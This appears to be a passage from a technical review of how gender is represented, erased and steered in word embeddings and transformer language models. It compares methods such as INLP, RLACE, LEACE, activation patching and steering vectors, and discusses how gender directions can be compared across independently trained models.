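Kresin and colleagues also used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Aylin Caliskan and colleagues published in 2017. The test compares two sets of target words, such as career words and family words, with two sets of gendered words, such as men's and women's names. Each target word's association score is the difference between its average cosine similarity to the men's names and its average cosine similarity to the women's names. The basic WEAT score is the difference between the average association scores of the career words and the family words. As Kresin and colleagues removed more components, the WEAT score fell slowly and unevenly, and sometimes rose again.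 Removing any single component made little difference to the score. Each removal also moved the word vectors further from their original positions, and words tended to lose more of their original neighbours.

The near-zero projections are compatible with the persistent associations because WEAT measures projection onto a different direction. If all vectors have length 1, a word's association score is its dot product with the difference between the average vector for men's names and the average vector for women's names. Dev and Phillips found a cosine of 0.81 in GloVe between a direction computed from names and one computed from gendered pairs. At that cosine, subtracting the gendered-pair direction would leave the difference between men's and women's names about 59% as long as before, which is enough for a test to detect.

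How much gender association remains after the gender direction is removed depends on the stereotype. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, removed the gender component from every word in the news embedding and measured WEAT effect sizes before and after. The career/family effect fell only from 1.62 to 1.33. The science/arts effect fell from 1.16 to 0.29, which is no longer statistically significant, and the maths/arts effect reversed sign, from 1.00 to −0.54.

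### Straight and curved subspaces

Vargas and Cotterell mainly wanted to test whether gender lies in a flat subspace, such as a line or a plane. They used kernel methods, which handle curved structure by first expanding each vector. For example, a vector (x, y) might become (x², xy, y²), and a flat subspace of the expanded vectors can correspond to a curved surface in the original space. They found gender components among the expanded seed pairs, removed those components and repeated the classifier test from *Lipstick on a Pig*.

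| Embedding | Before removal | Flat subspace removed | Curved subspace removed (three kernels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 97.4% | 70.2% | 71.5% to 72.0% |
| GloVe | 97.8% | 75.7% | 75.3% to 91.4% |

The non-linear subspaces did no better than the linear one, and one did much worse on GloVe. Vargas and Cotterell conclude that a linear subspace is a suitable assumption, though they add that another non-linear technique might work better.

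This is good evidence that the contrast within the seed pairs is roughly straight. But accuracies of 70% and 76% are well above chance, so the flat subspace doesn't contain everything a classifier can use. Both kinds of subspace came from the same seed pairs, so both would miss the link between "rookie" and "training camp", which has little to do with the difference between "he" and "she".

Later techniques remove much more. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) compares several on GloVe. A classifier could still identify a word's gender 96.3% of the time after LEACE, a linear method, but only about 53–54% of the time after two non-linear methods, FaRM and KRaM. However, the non-linear methods preserved less of each word's original neighbourhood. On a scale where 1 means that words keep their original neighbourhoods and 0.5 is chance, they scored between 0.62 and 0.67, while LEACE scored 0.94.

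The 96.3% figure is consistent with LEACE having done its task. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), LEACE changes the vectors as little as possible on average while achieving "linear guardedness", which means roughly that no linear classifier can do better than one that ignores the vectors. This holds exactly only for the data used to fit LEACE, and it doesn't cover non-linear classifiers. Suppose that, after erasure, half of the feminine words are at −1 on some axis, half are at +1, and all the masculine words are at 0. Both groups average 0, so no single cut-off separates them well, but the rule "feminine if far from zero" is right every time.

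Even a linear score can keep some information about gender when the two groups have equal averages. If three feminine texts score −1, −1 and 2 and three masculine texts all score 0, both groups average 0. Yet the masculine text scores higher in two thirds of the feminine–masculine pairs, so the AUC differs from the 0.5 expected from guessing. Researchers who claim that a method has "removed gender" therefore need to specify which classifiers and measure they used.

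### Choosing which direction to remove

Researchers who have thousands of labelled words or sentences, rather than ten seed pairs, can look for the direction whose removal most reduces a classifier's ability to predict gender. They commonly choose this direction in one of three ways.

A linear classifier separates the two groups with a flat boundary, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary, called its normal, is an obvious one to remove. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which removes the normal, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats. One round usually isn't enough, because several directions can each capture part of the difference between the groups.

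A simpler choice of direction is the difference of means, the average feminine vector minus the average masculine one. Removing this direction from every vector makes the two averages equal.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, describe the remaining approach, adversarial erasure, as a game. One side picks a small number of dimensions to remove, and the other trains the best linear classifier it can on the rest. Their algorithm, RLACE, alternates between improving the classifier and improving the removal, searching for the dimensions whose removal makes even the best remaining classifier perform as poorly as possible.

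An invented example shows why the choice of direction matters. Suppose feminine sentences cluster around (2, 0.5) and masculine ones around (−2, −0.5), with a standard deviation of 3 on the horizontal axis and 0.1 on the vertical. The groups overlap a lot horizontally but hardly at all vertically, so a good linear classifier uses the vertical axis almost exclusively and is nearly always right. If we remove that axis, a new classifier can still use the horizontal one and label about 75% of the sentences correctly. If we instead remove the direction between the two means, (4, 1), both groups have the same centre and spread, and accuracy falls to 50%.

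Ravfogel and colleagues prove a version of this for linear regression, which predicts the label as a number. If X is the table of vectors and y is the list of labels, INLP's first direction is (X′X)⁻¹X′y, but the best direction to remove is X′y. The factor (X′X)⁻¹ shrinks directions in which the vectors vary a lot, like the horizontal axis in the example. When the groups are equally large and the labels are +1 and −1, X′y points along the difference of means. Adversarial erasure then removes the same direction as the difference of means, and removing that one direction is enough. Ravfogel and colleagues have no such formula for the classifiers that researchers use more often, and rely on RLACE for those.

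Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, explain geometrically the weakness of the normal to a support vector machine's boundary. A support vector machine finds the widest gap between two groups, so only the points near the gap affect the boundary, and the rest of each group can lie almost anywhere behind them. The mean depends on every point, although a few extreme outliers can distort it.

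A comparison of INLP and the difference-of-means method used GloVe vectors for 7,500 feminine, 7,500 masculine and 7,500 neutral words. INLP usually needs 10 to 15 rounds to stop a linear classifier from predicting gender, while the difference-of-means method needs only one projection for two groups. On the three groups, linear accuracy fell to 34.1% after the difference-of-means method and 34.9% after INLP, both close to chance. Non-linear classifiers still reached 82% and 85%, respectively.

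INLP did better than a single projection on two of three WEAT tests, but Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by adding random projections to their single projection. A lower WEAT score after many projections may therefore reflect general damage to the embedding rather than the removal of more gender associations. This complicates any result from removing components one after another, including the one in Kresin and colleagues.

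The difference of means also seems more stable in small samples. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of response styles in language models rather than gender, estimated directions separately from two halves of its data. The two difference-of-means directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82. The two directions from ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights, had a cosine similarity of 0.29, although both methods separated new examples equally well on average.

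### Removing gender from GPT-2

Fabien Roger tried a linear classifier and RLACE on activations from the middle of GPT-2, a 48-layer transformer from 2019. He trained the classifier to distinguish sentences about women from sentences about men, and it was right about 95% of the time. He then removed the direction perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary from the activations. A new classifier still reached 90% accuracy, and the model's output hardly changed.

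With the single direction that RLACE found, accuracy fell to about 50%. The output changed much more, and GPT-2 sometimes wrote "she" where "he" was more appropriate. The two directions overlapped considerably, with a cosine of 0.6 (an angle of about 53 degrees), but only RLACE's had much influence on the pronouns.

When Roger reversed the component along the RLACE direction, the effect was stronger than when he set it to its median value. After the prompt "Ezra is such a prick! Yesterday", the unaltered model used "he" in all three continuations. The word appeared in two of the three with the median value and in none with the component reversed. Three continuations are very few, but one would expect this order if the model uses the direction.

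One reader objected that the classifier was probably measuring outliers and borderline cases rather than the concept of gender. Roger replied that it couldn't have learned only from outliers, because it labelled nearly all the sentences correctly. He agreed that the classifier had found a correlation, and that the model might not use it. The reader answered that when one boundary separates two groups almost perfectly, many others usually do too, and the borderline cases largely determine which one the classifier learns.

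The objection seems right about where the direction comes from, and Roger later accepted much the same explanation from Haghighatkhah and colleagues. He was still right to reply that the classifier had found real information about gender. But an accurate classifier has not necessarily found all of that information, or the part the model uses. Roger got the same pattern with left-wing and right-wing politics, so it isn't specific to gender.

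### Patching one sentence into another

Removal pushes activations into places where the model may never have seen them during training. Activation patching avoids some of this by copying a value from one run of the model into another. Suppose sentence A is "but her favorite color is" and sentence B is "but his favorite color is". At some layer, the researcher takes B's activation and replaces its component along a unit vector d with A's:

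patched activation = h(B) + [(h(A) − h(B))·d] d

The rest of the model then runs as usual. If d carries everything the model uses to distinguish the two sentences, the prediction should match the one for "her", with, for example, a higher probability for "pink" and a lower one for "blue".

In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Fabien Roger used this test to search for a gender direction in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. His method, causal direction extraction, starts with an arbitrary d and adjusts it until the patched run's predictions match those for sentence A as closely as possible. He trained d on simple sentences in which "She took" leads to "her" and "He took" leads to "his". He then tested it on harder ones, such as the sentences about colours or the pair "Arden loves to dance, but" and "Arden loves to fight, but", where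 the model has to predict "she" or "he".

Probes did badly on this test, and so did the difference between "she" and "he" in the output table. RLACE worked fairly well and causal direction extraction slightly better. Both directions also worked to some extent on French sentences, although the training sentences were all in English. This suggests that they do more than exchange the English words "his" and "her". The results don't show that the directions are free of stereotype, because a direction scores higher on the tests about colours, dancing and fighting if it carries stereotypes along with pronouns.

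Roger lists three limitations of patching:

- It requires pairs of sentences that differ only in the concept. Such pairs are easy to write for gender but hard for many other concepts.
- A direction that carried gender and ten other things would pass just as easily, so he used tests about politics and facts as controls.
- Success on the test sentences doesn't guarantee success on other text.

The last of these mattered when Roger later tested his method on ordinary web text with the pronouns and names swapped automatically. It worked much less well there, whereas removing the difference of means still worked reasonably well. Removing the gender direction also did not consistently reduce bias on standard benchmarks. He says these results made him less excited about the technique. He also plays down its lead over RLACE, which gave different directions on different runs and may have done worse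 by chance.

### Editing what a model believes about names

A small informal study changed GPT-J's weights instead of its activations. It used a technique for editing facts, which computes the change to one layer's output that would make the model output, for example, that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The experimenter used the prompt "Name: [name]. Gender:" with 500 women's and 500 men's names, and computed for each name the change that would make the model output the opposite gender.

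A linear classifier trained on 70% of these changes distinguished "female to male" from "male to female" perfectly on the remaining 30%. The experimenter then built a single vector that the classifier would score as strongly "female to male", with every entry between −1 and 1. Adding it made the model treat women's names as men's and left a man's name unchanged. Subtracting it had the opposite effect. It worked for every name the experimenter reports trying except "Sabrina".

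This result is compatible with Roger's finding that a classifier's direction has little influence on the output, because the two classifiers learned from different data. This one learned from changes that already flipped the answer, while Roger's learned from ordinary activations, which contain many differences that may not affect the model's output. The perfect accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds, because half of the changes had been optimised to produce one answer and half the other. The shared vector may therefore do little more than promote the word "male" after "Gender:". A reader also noticed that the text after the gender label changed completely, which suggests that the edit affected more than gender.

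### Steering

Steering adds or changes a component while the model runs, without changing the weights. In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) computed gender vectors for eight models with between 1.8 and 13 billion parameters. They prompted each model to name the gender indicated by a sentence. They defined "disparity" as the probability of feminine answers minus that of masculine answers, which ranges from −1 to 1.

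They then calculated a weighted difference of means. It takes the average activation of neutral prompts as its zero point and gives more weight to prompts where the model's answer was more one-sided. In each model they chose one layer, generally a late one, by checking whether projections onto the vector had the same sign as the disparity. At that layer, they changed the activation as follows:

h′ = h + λ(h·v)v

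The vector v is the gender vector scaled to length 1. Setting λ = −1 subtracts the component along v, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with word vectors, and λ = −2 reverses that component. The table gives the typical size (root mean square) of the disparity before and after subtraction.

| Model | Before | Ordinary difference of means | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
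| Ministral-8B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

In Mistral-Nemo, one direction at one layer accounts for almost the whole effect. In Llama-3.1 and OLMo-2, about half or more of the disparity remains after the subtraction, so these models must also use gender information that it doesn't remove. That information might lie along other directions, or later layers might recover it from other tokens.

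The disparity that Cyberey and colleagues call "bias" isn't always a fault, because they replaced explicit gender words with neutral ones in only half of the dataset. For a sentence containing "she", a strongly feminine answer is correct, and a model with a disparity of zero can no longer infer gender from the pronoun. The results therefore support the claim that the direction affects the model's judgement of gender more strongly than the claim that removing it makes the model fairer.

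The vector worked less well on new material. On a task where Qwen-1.8B had to fill in a missing pronoun, the projections correlated with the model's preferences (0.82), but most were on the feminine side even when the model favoured "he". Subtraction helped only after Cyberey and colleagues shifted the zero point to the average activation of the new sentences. The news embedding had the same problem, with "male" scoring slightly feminine. The direction seems to transfer between datasets better than the zero point does.

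In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) apply gender steering vectors to simulated decisions about trials, credit, college admissions and medical diagnosis. They remove explicit mentions of gender from the text, then subtract the existing gender component from the model's activations and add a fixed amount in either direction. The models' decisions often changed substantially, even where swapping gender words in the text had suggested little bias. They intend the vector to include stereotyped traits as well as explicit gender, so a changed decision could reflect a trait such as assertiveness rather than gender itself.

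Steering can succeed without erasing the original gender. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) changed the final activations of Llama-2-7B to favour the opposite gender. Adding a vector made the model prefer words of the target gender in 92.6% of cases. However, a newly trained probe could identify the original gender 99.3% of the time, up from 78.1% before the change, perhaps because the shift left a recognisable trace. The study's non-linear method succeeded in 99.2% of cases and reduced the probe's accuracy to 63.3%, but it also made a person's profession harder to identify.

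### Feminine, masculine and neutral neurons

All these methods treat gender as a contrast between two poles. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* adds a neutral category for wording such as "they" and "person". The researchers selected neurons (units inside a transformer's layers) that were clearly more active for one of the three categories than for the other two. They prompted Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 to rewrite sentences in a target gender, and switched off the neurons for the other categories.

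If the neurons control gendered wording, the intervention should make words of the target gender more common, or at least no rarer, and the other kinds rarer. For feminine and masculine targets, the changes were mostly in the right direction but small. The largest, in Llama 3.1, raised the share of feminine words by 0.89 percentage points. For neutral targets, the intervention worked in only one of the four combinations of model and dataset. Two human judges found the requested gender in 94% and 99% of the altered rewrites, compared with 87% and 85% without the intervention, but one judge thought the altered rewrites preserved the original meaning less often.

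This study gives only weak support for the idea that neutral wording is a separate signal rather than the midpoint between "she" and "he". The selection rule would produce separate sets of neurons for any three categories that differ enough, and the neutral neurons had the least reliable effect. Because the prompts already named the target gender, the experiment also provides little evidence about how a model chooses gendered words on its own.

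### One direction, several, or one per layer

The number of gender directions depends partly on how many categories the researcher uses. The averages of two groups at one layer differ along a single line, so removing one direction is enough to make them equal. A finding that gender is "one-dimensional" in this sense follows from using two labels. With feminine, masculine and neutral groups, the three averages normally define a plane, so two directions are needed. Haghighatkhah and colleagues use n − 1 projections for n groups.

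The 10 to 15 rounds of INLP aren't a count of gender directions either. In the two-dimensional example, INLP would need two rounds to remove a difference that lies along a single line, because its first classifier gives more weight to the axis with less overlap. The seed pairs are a better guide. In the embeddings described so far, their largest component accounts for about half to 60% of their variance and the rest is spread over many smaller components, so there is one dominant direction with a good deal of variation around it.

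In a transformer, the dominant direction also changes with depth. Roger found that the best direction in GPT-J seems to turn gradually, and that directions 15 layers apart probably have a cosine below 0.5. If each layer turned the direction by about 17 degrees, each time towards a new part of the space, the cosine would fall to about 0.5 after 15 layers. The difference between "she" and "he" in the output table works as a gender direction at the last layer for simple sentences, but fails in the middle layers.

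Later layers can also restore information removed at an earlier one, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* removes its direction at all 80 layers of the model rather than at one. The source of the direction may matter too. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) uses one gender direction from text and another from images, and doesn't claim that they are the same.

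The most defensible description of gender in a transformer is that each layer has one dominant direction for the contrast between feminine and masculine, with weaker directions for associated topics and stereotypes. The dominant direction is similar in neighbouring layers, but two directions from distant layers of GPT-J can be less alike than the directions that Dev and Phillips obtained from names and from gendered pairs in a single GloVe embedding. The term "the gender direction" of a transformer is therefore incomplete without the layer, the set of examples and the method used to find it.

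## Comparing independently trained models

A gender direction from one layer of GPT-J may fit a distant layer of the same model badly. Comparing two separately trained models is even harder. Activations in the Dutch BERT and GPT-J have different numbers of dimensions, so we can't compute a cosine between their gender directions. Even when the dimensions match, the cosine is uninformative because each model arranges its vectors in an arbitrary orientation.

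### The rotation problem

Word2vec's training loss depends only on dot products between word vectors and context vectors. If we apply the same rotation to all of these vectors, the dot products and the loss stay the same. Training therefore doesn't favour any orientation, and two runs on the same text can produce vectors that are rotated differently.

Suppose model A is the earlier drawing and model B is the same drawing turned 90 degrees anticlockwise, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x).

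| Word | Model A | Model B | Gender score in A | Gender score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| woman | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| king | (4, −1) | (1, 4) | −1 | −1 |
| queen | (4, 1) | (−1, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| nurse | (0, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The gender direction (woman − man, scaled to length 1) is (0, 1) in model A and (−1, 0) in model B. The cosine between these directions is 0, even though every word has the same score in both models, every cosine between two words is the same, and king − man + woman equals queen in both. In 300 dimensions, a random rotation would nearly always leave the two directions close to a right angle.

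Models can also differ by a stretch, which does change angles. Park and colleagues showed that the final prediction step alone can't rule this out. Murphy and Brostow (2026) point out in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that the design of most transformers restricts such stretches. Each layer rescales an activation to a standard length before reading it. Rotating all the activations doesn't change their lengths, so the next layer can undo the rotation exactly. But stretching one axis changes the lengths by different amounts, and no linear step after the rescaling can undo that. The angles inside one such transformer are therefore meaningful, but another transformer could still have different angles.

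### Three valid comparisons

The simplest solution is to compare gender scores instead of directions. Researchers choose words in both models' vocabularies, score each word with each model's own gender direction, and correlate the two sets of scores. In the table above, the correlation is 1.

A high correlation doesn't prove that the directions match, though. Suppose that two models have identical vectors for a list of occupations, and that the occupations vary ten times as much along one axis, say from manual to office work, as along a second. If the supposed gender direction is (0.6, 0.8) in one model and (0.8, −0.6) in the other, the two directions are at right angles, but the occupations' scores along them have a correlation of 0.98 because both directions include a large share of the manual–office axis. A useful control is to check how well scores agree along directions unrelated to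 gender.

Alignment maps allow a more direct test:

1. Choose several thousand words that both models contain, leaving out the seed pairs and other gendered words.
2. Find the rotation R that brings model A's vectors for these words as close as possible to model B's.
3. Apply R to model A's gender direction and compute its cosine with model B's.
4. Repeat the procedure with the words wrongly matched, so that "table" in one model goes with "river" in the other, to see what cosine arises by chance.

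The standard solution to step 2 is the orthogonal Procrustes method. If X and Y are the two tables of vectors, with matching words in the same rows, a singular value decomposition splits Y′X into UΣV′, where Σ only stretches axes. Dropping Σ gives R = UV′. R may include a reflection as well as a rotation.

Step 1 can't remove every trace of gender. Suppose the only shared word is "throne", at (5, 0) in model A and (0, 5) in model B. A 90-degree rotation fits perfectly, but so does the reflection that swaps the two coordinates, and the reflection maps model A's feminine direction to model B's masculine direction. Adding "nurse" rules out the reflection, because "nurse" has a gender component in both models. A map fitted on non-gender words therefore relies on stereotyped words to locate the gender axis. If it maps model A's gender direction to model B's, stereotyped words and gendered words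 are related in much the same way in both models.

Researchers can also fit an unrestricted linear map, which can stretch and shear the vectors. A map between two models with 4,096 numbers per vector has nearly 17 million entries. When there are fewer words than dimensions, such a map can usually match any list of word vectors to any other perfectly, so its accuracy is meaningful only on words left out of the fitting.

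The remaining comparison moves a steering vector from one model to another and checks whether it changes the second model's output. This tests whether the second model uses the direction, which a cosine can't show. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, explain that steering vectors and probes must be converted differently when they are moved between models. Suppose that model B has the same activations as model A except that the second coordinate is doubled. A steering vector of (1, 1) in A then becomes (1, 2) in B. But a probe that adds A's two coordinates must halve the second one in B to give the same reading, so (1, 1) becomes (1, 0.5). The cosine between the two results is 0.8. If B's activations were a pure rotation of A's, the two results would be identical.

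Linear maps between activations usually include a constant, which cancels when we subtract one activation from another and so shouldn't affect a steering vector. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) nevertheless adds the constant when it maps steering vectors from small models to larger ones.

### A new random seed

The smallest change researchers can make is to train the same model on the same text with a different random seed, a number that sets the random choices in training. This seed is unrelated to the seed pairs that define gender.

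Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, trained 32 embeddings for each combination of two algorithms (skip-gram and GloVe) and three corpora (two Reddit forums and a set of Wikipedia articles). They scored words with 23 gendered pairs and measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the scores are identical across random seeds and falls towards 0 as they depend more on the seed. Most words and most gendered pairs scored above 0.6, which they regard as acceptable. Rare words tended to score lower. In the skip-gram embeddings of Wikipedia, 0.1% of the full vocabulary scored below 0.5, ten times the rate among 10,000 common words.

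Du and colleagues found that gender scores depended more on the scoring formula than on the random seed. They compared a difference of cosines, a projection, and a count of masculine and feminine neighbours, and the three had low consistency for most words. Correlating two models' gender scores is therefore informative only if both models were scored with the same formula.

Transformers seem less stable, at least in their outputs. In *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, Tang and Jiang (2022) compared five BERT models from the MultiBERTs, which were trained with different random seeds. They gave each model sentences such as "___ is a nurse" for 923 professions and divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". For each seed, they averaged the ratios over saved copies from the second half of training. The correlation between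 seeds was only about 0.60, and all the pairwise correlations were above 0.40.

The ratios also changed within a single training run. In RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, the standard deviation of a profession's ratio was between 21% and 95% of its average, even after the model's prediction error had stopped falling. Neither how often the profession appears in books nor how confidently the model chose a pronoun explained the changes. Tang and Jiang conclude that a single training run isn't enough for a reliable estimate of gender bias.

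The choice of measure may have affected the result. Ratios of 10 and 0.1 represent equally strong preferences for "he" and "she" respectively, but 10 is much further from the neutral value of 1. An ordinary correlation therefore gives most weight to a few strongly masculine professions. Taking the logarithm of each ratio would put equally strong preferences at equal distances from neutral.

The experiment also measures behaviour, not geometry. Two BERTs could have matching gender directions but weight them differently when predicting a pronoun after "is a plumber". The MultiBERTs would be well suited to a geometric test, because researchers could fit a rotation between each pair of seeds and check where it maps the gender direction. PolyPythias, a similar collection of small left-to-right models, would also be well suited.

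### A new algorithm and a new corpus

Bolukbasi and colleagues compared their word2vec embedding of Google News with a GloVe embedding of web pages. They projected the same occupations onto she − he in each embedding and found a rank correlation of 0.81 between the two sets of projections. They conclude that gender stereotypes are widespread in embeddings and aren't specific to one corpus or to word2vec.

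The result supports this conclusion, because the ranking largely survived a change in both the algorithm and the text. Since both changed, we can't tell which caused the remaining disagreement. Some of it must also come from using a single seed pair, which gives noisy scores in any embedding. Other features of the test may have raised the correlation. If the comparison included words such as "businesswoman", which Bolukbasi and colleagues left out when they listed the most extreme occupations, agreement would be easier. News articles and web pages are also both written mostly by people who share the conventions of written English.

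The two embeddings agree with each other much better than the news embedding agrees with the crowd workers' ratings of the same occupations (a correlation of 0.51). We would expect this if the embeddings share something that people's judgements of stereotypes don't capture, such as the topics that writers associate with each job. The difference could also arise because the crowd ratings are coarse, with only eleven possible values.

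The correlation of 0.81 between two embeddings with different algorithms and corpora isn't directly comparable to the 0.60 between BERT models that differ only in their seeds. Bolukbasi and colleagues got the first figure by comparing the ranks of 327 mostly familiar occupations, whereas Tang and Jiang got the second by comparing raw ratios for 923 professions, most of them from a list on Wikipedia. A correlation between models is easier to interpret next to the correlation between seeds for the same words and measure.

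### New sizes and architectures

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, compared models of different sizes within the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. For each model, they took the vectors of the same 20,000 tokens and calculated the cosine between every pair. They then correlated one model's table of cosines with another's. The tables can be compared even if the models' vectors are rotated relative to each other or have different numbers of dimensions, because rotation doesn't change the cosines and every table covers the same pairs of tokens.

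Most correlations within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families were high, while those within Gemma 2 were low. The larger Llama 3 models have separate tables for input and output tokens, and only their output tables agreed well with those of other models. Lee and colleagues assume that models in a family share much of their training data, so these models aren't very independent.

Lee and colleagues also moved steering vectors between models. They fitted a linear map on the output vectors of 100,000 tokens and applied it to steering vectors from the middle layers. This can work because a change to the residual stream in the middle layers can persist to the final layer. They tested vectors for behaviours such as flattery and refusal in Llama 3, and a vector for toxic language in GPT-2. In most cases, the transferred vector had effects similar to the model's own vector. They didn't test a gender vector.

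Sadeghi and Becker compared Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, which come from different companies. They fitted maps between the models' activations for 12,800 Wikipedia texts, chosen without regard to any concept. They then used these maps to transfer directions for truthfulness and sentiment from each model to each of the other two, giving six transfers per concept.

The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC that the target model's own probe achieved. The difference of means, used for steering, kept 44% to 93% of its effect and did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 transfers. By this measure, directions for detecting a concept transfer between models better than directions for changing it.

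Sadeghi and Becker treat this only as a tendency, because nine of the 12 transfers were inconclusive by the thresholds they set in advance. AUC also makes the probes look better, because scores near the maximum leave little room for differences. On a scale without a maximum, the probes kept 65% to 79%. The maps also fitted the reviews and factual answers less well than the Wikipedia texts, so some of the loss may come from the maps rather than the models.

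Researchers could repeat this experiment for gender, but they would need different texts to fit the map between the models. Wikipedia sentences have no particular connection to sentiment, but many contain "he" or "she", so a map fitted on them would already match gendered activations in one model to those in the other.

### One rotation for many words

Murphy and Brostow ran the broadest test, with 45 language, image and mixed models. They represented each word by the direction at a chosen layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. To find this direction, they estimated how, on average over many texts, small changes in the layer's activation affect the final activation.

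They then compared the models' tables of cosines between word vectors, much as Lee and colleagues did. Their similarity index averages 0 for unrelated tables and is 1 for proportional ones. For language models from different families, the index rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 near the last layer. The output vectors alone gave 0.64. When they removed what GloVe vectors and co-occurrence statistics could predict, the late-layer figure fell only to 0.72, so the simplest statistics of shared text explain little of the agreement.

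Murphy and Brostow next fitted a rotation from one model to another on 6,000 words and applied it to the vectors for 300 others. They steered the second model with each rotated vector and looked at the side effects on about 2,500 other words. Pushing a model towards "dog", for instance, should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". If the two models relate the words in the same way, the rotated "dog" vector should have side effects that match those of the second model's own "dog" vector.

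They also tested image classifiers trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories without seeing any text. Here they measured how much a rotated vector raised the score of the intended category or word, in natural-log units.

| Transfer | Rotation | Best linear map | Mismatched words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between language models, middle layers (correlation of side effects) | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0 or below |
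| Between language models, late layers (correlation of side effects) | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0 or below |
| Language model to image classifier (rise in score) | 3.10 | 3.68 | 0.06 |
| Image classifier to language model (rise in score) | 3.11 | 3.66 | −0.01 |

A rotation thus does nearly as well as a map that can also stretch and shear. Because rotations preserve angles, a gender direction keeps its angle with every other direction rotated with it. The agreement between language models and text-free classifiers is only partial, however. The rotated vectors had only 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors, and about two thirds of the rise they produced was shared with closely related categories.

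In one demonstration, Murphy and Brostow took the vector elephant − dog from a Llama model trained only on text and added it to the image patches of Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. Qwen3-VL then identified an elephant in a photo of a dog. When they used two dog photos side by side and added the vector to one half, the change affected only that half in 92% of tests.

Woman − man has the same form as elephant − dog, so it would be a natural next test. Murphy and Brostow don't single out gender in their main results. Their vocabulary excludes very common function words and words of three letters or fewer, so "she", "he" and "man" are missing, but pairs such as mother/father are long enough to be included. Image classifiers would be less useful for this test because their categories are mostly animals and objects.

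### Similar answers without similar geometry

Models from different companies often associate the same places with the same gender. *SPAGBias* (Su, Lou and colleagues, 2026) asked six language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, whether men or women were more likely to be found in each of 62 places, and compared the probabilities the models gave to the two answers. The average correlation between models was above 0.6. The models tended to associate garages and sports fields with men, and kitchens and beauty salons with women.

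The models agree in behaviour, but two models could give the same answer about garages even if one has a strong gender direction and the other relies on many separate associations between places and people. The question also requires a choice between two genders, so the models' answers can't differ on whether a place has a gender at all.

Models can also rank places in the same order but differ in how strongly they prefer one gender. In repeated sampling, Phi-3 showed a statistically significant preference for one gender in all 62 places, but one of the DeepSeek models did so in only 32. A correlation doesn't measure this difference, just as it doesn't measure the length of a gender component in an embedding.

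### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Some researchers expect models to form similar representations because they are learning about the same world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) call this the Platonic representation hypothesis in *Position*. They argue that as models grow, even those trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) describes one of their experiments, which compared five vision models and 11 language models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. More capable models had more similar representations.

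Murphy and Brostow's results partly fit this hypothesis. Similarity between language models rose with size up to about one billion parameters, then levelled off. Image models trained without category labels or captions resembled language models in their activations, but not in how changes to those activations affect the output.

Critics doubt how far the Wikipedia experiment generalises. Alexei Efros told Quanta Magazine that its images and captions contained very similar information by design, and that much of what people see can't be put into words. Christopher Wolfram warned that a result from one dataset may not hold for a more unusual one. The overlap between images and captions matters for gender because a caption such as "a woman on a horse" already states the person's gender.

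Overall similarity is also a poor measure of whether two models represent gender alike, because it averages over so many word pairs (about 200 million in the comparison by Lee and colleagues) and gender makes up a small part of it. Shuffling the gender scores of all the occupations in one model would change most of the cosines between typical occupations by about 0.01 or less. Two models could therefore have nearly identical overall geometry but different gender scores for occupations. Models with different overall geometry could also have similar gender directions, so the low similarity within the Gemma 2 family doesn't mean that its models' gender directions differ.

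### Other attributes as a baseline

To say that models agree especially well on gender, we need to know how well they agree on other things. The most direct comparison comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), which trained 20 word2vec models on news and Wikipedia, changing only the random seed. The models all scored between 76.2% and 76.7% on analogies, and the Word Embedding Association Test found strong gender associations in all of them. But results on three tests of associations with race varied considerably, and in many cases the seed determined whether an association was statistically significant.

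Gender was thus more stable than race in these embeddings, but the test words may be the cause. Association tests for race typically use lists of first names, many of which are probably much rarer than "she" or "mother". Du and colleagues found that rare words have less reliable scores, so a difference in word frequency alone could produce this result. The study also notes that a different corpus could change which associations depend on the seed.

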